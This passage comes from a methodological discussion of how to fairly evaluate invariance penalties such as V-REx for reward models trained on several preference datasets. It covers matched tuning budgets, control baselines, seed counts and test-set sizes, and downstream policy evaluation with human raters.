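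IRMv1, V-REx, Fishr and every other method should start from the same model, make the same number of passes over the data, and be tuned with the same number of randomly chosen hyperparameter settings. If V-REx is tuned with 40 settings and pooled training with ten, V-REx has more chances to get a good learning rate, whatever its penalty does. Four comparisons would help identify the source of any gain.

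| Comparison | Explanation that a gain over it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Pooled training with the same tuning budget | The invariant method had more tuning |
| Pooled training with equal and tuned source weights | Small or difficult sources counted for more |
| Anchoring, GRM's text-generation loss or early stopping | Any restriction on fine-tuning would have helped |
| The same penalty with shuffled source labels | The penalty helped for reasons unrelated to the sources |

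V-REx merely reweights the sources as long as its effective weights stay positive, so the researchers should record these weights during training. If the weights never become negative and tuned pooling does equally well, V-REx may only be an automatic way to choose them.

The regularised baselines need tuning too. Le and colleagues found that the best strength for the penalty on parameter changes differed between the two unseen datasets, so a single default value could make this baseline look weaker than it is.

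In the shuffled control, researchers would randomly assign prompts to groups of the original sizes, keeping all pairs from each prompt together and leaving each pair's weight in the ordinary loss unchanged. The penalty can still shrink the margins or add noise to the updates, but the groups no longer identify which source a cue came from. If the shuffled version works as well, source differences do not explain the gain.

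Karlekar and colleagues' test with mislabeled environments shows why this control is useful. In a task with two environments, they randomly flipped half of the environment labels, which removed all the information in them. On test data with the cue reversed, the shared direction's accuracy rose from 83.5% to 88.0% for GPT-2 and fell from 77.6% to 75.0% for Ministral-3B. Ordinary logistic regression scored 19.2% and 7.2%, respectively. Most of the shared direction's advantage therefore did not depend on knowing the environments, although the residuals became much less similar to those learned from correct labels.

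### What to measure

Three seeds are too few to detect a one-point gain on a single source. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as it often does in Le and colleagues' results, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of 0.57 points. Ten seeds reduce this to 0.31. The test set also needs to be large enough. If two reward models disagree on 15% of pairs, it takes about 9,400 test pairs to bring the sampling error of the difference in their accuracy down to 0.4 points, and HH-RLHF's helpfulness test set has only 2,332.

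The results should include accuracy on the worst source as well as the average, since an invariance method is meant to protect against the worst case. They should also include the drop in accuracy on each source relative to a model trained on that source, because the source with the lowest accuracy may not have the largest drop. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on UltraFeedback and tested on HH-RLHF was less accurate than one trained on HH-RLHF and tested on UltraFeedback, but the drop was larger on UltraFeedback (13.8 points against 12.4).

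Finally, researchers should optimise a policy against each reward model, using prompts from the held-out source. They can first choose the best of several responses, which takes little compute, and then use reinforcement learning, which is a harder test. Every policy should start from the same language model, and they should compare the policies at the same distance from it. Otherwise, a reward model with smaller score differences could look safer only because its policy had changed less.

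Human raters should then compare the policies' responses, because a judge model trained on the same preference datasets could share the reward models' biases. Tasks with checkable answers, such as Wu and Choudhury's prompts that call for either an answer or a refusal, would make part of this evaluation cheaper. A developer who wants a reward model for RLHF has little reason to use a penalty that raises accuracy on held-out pairs but doesn't improve the resulting policy.
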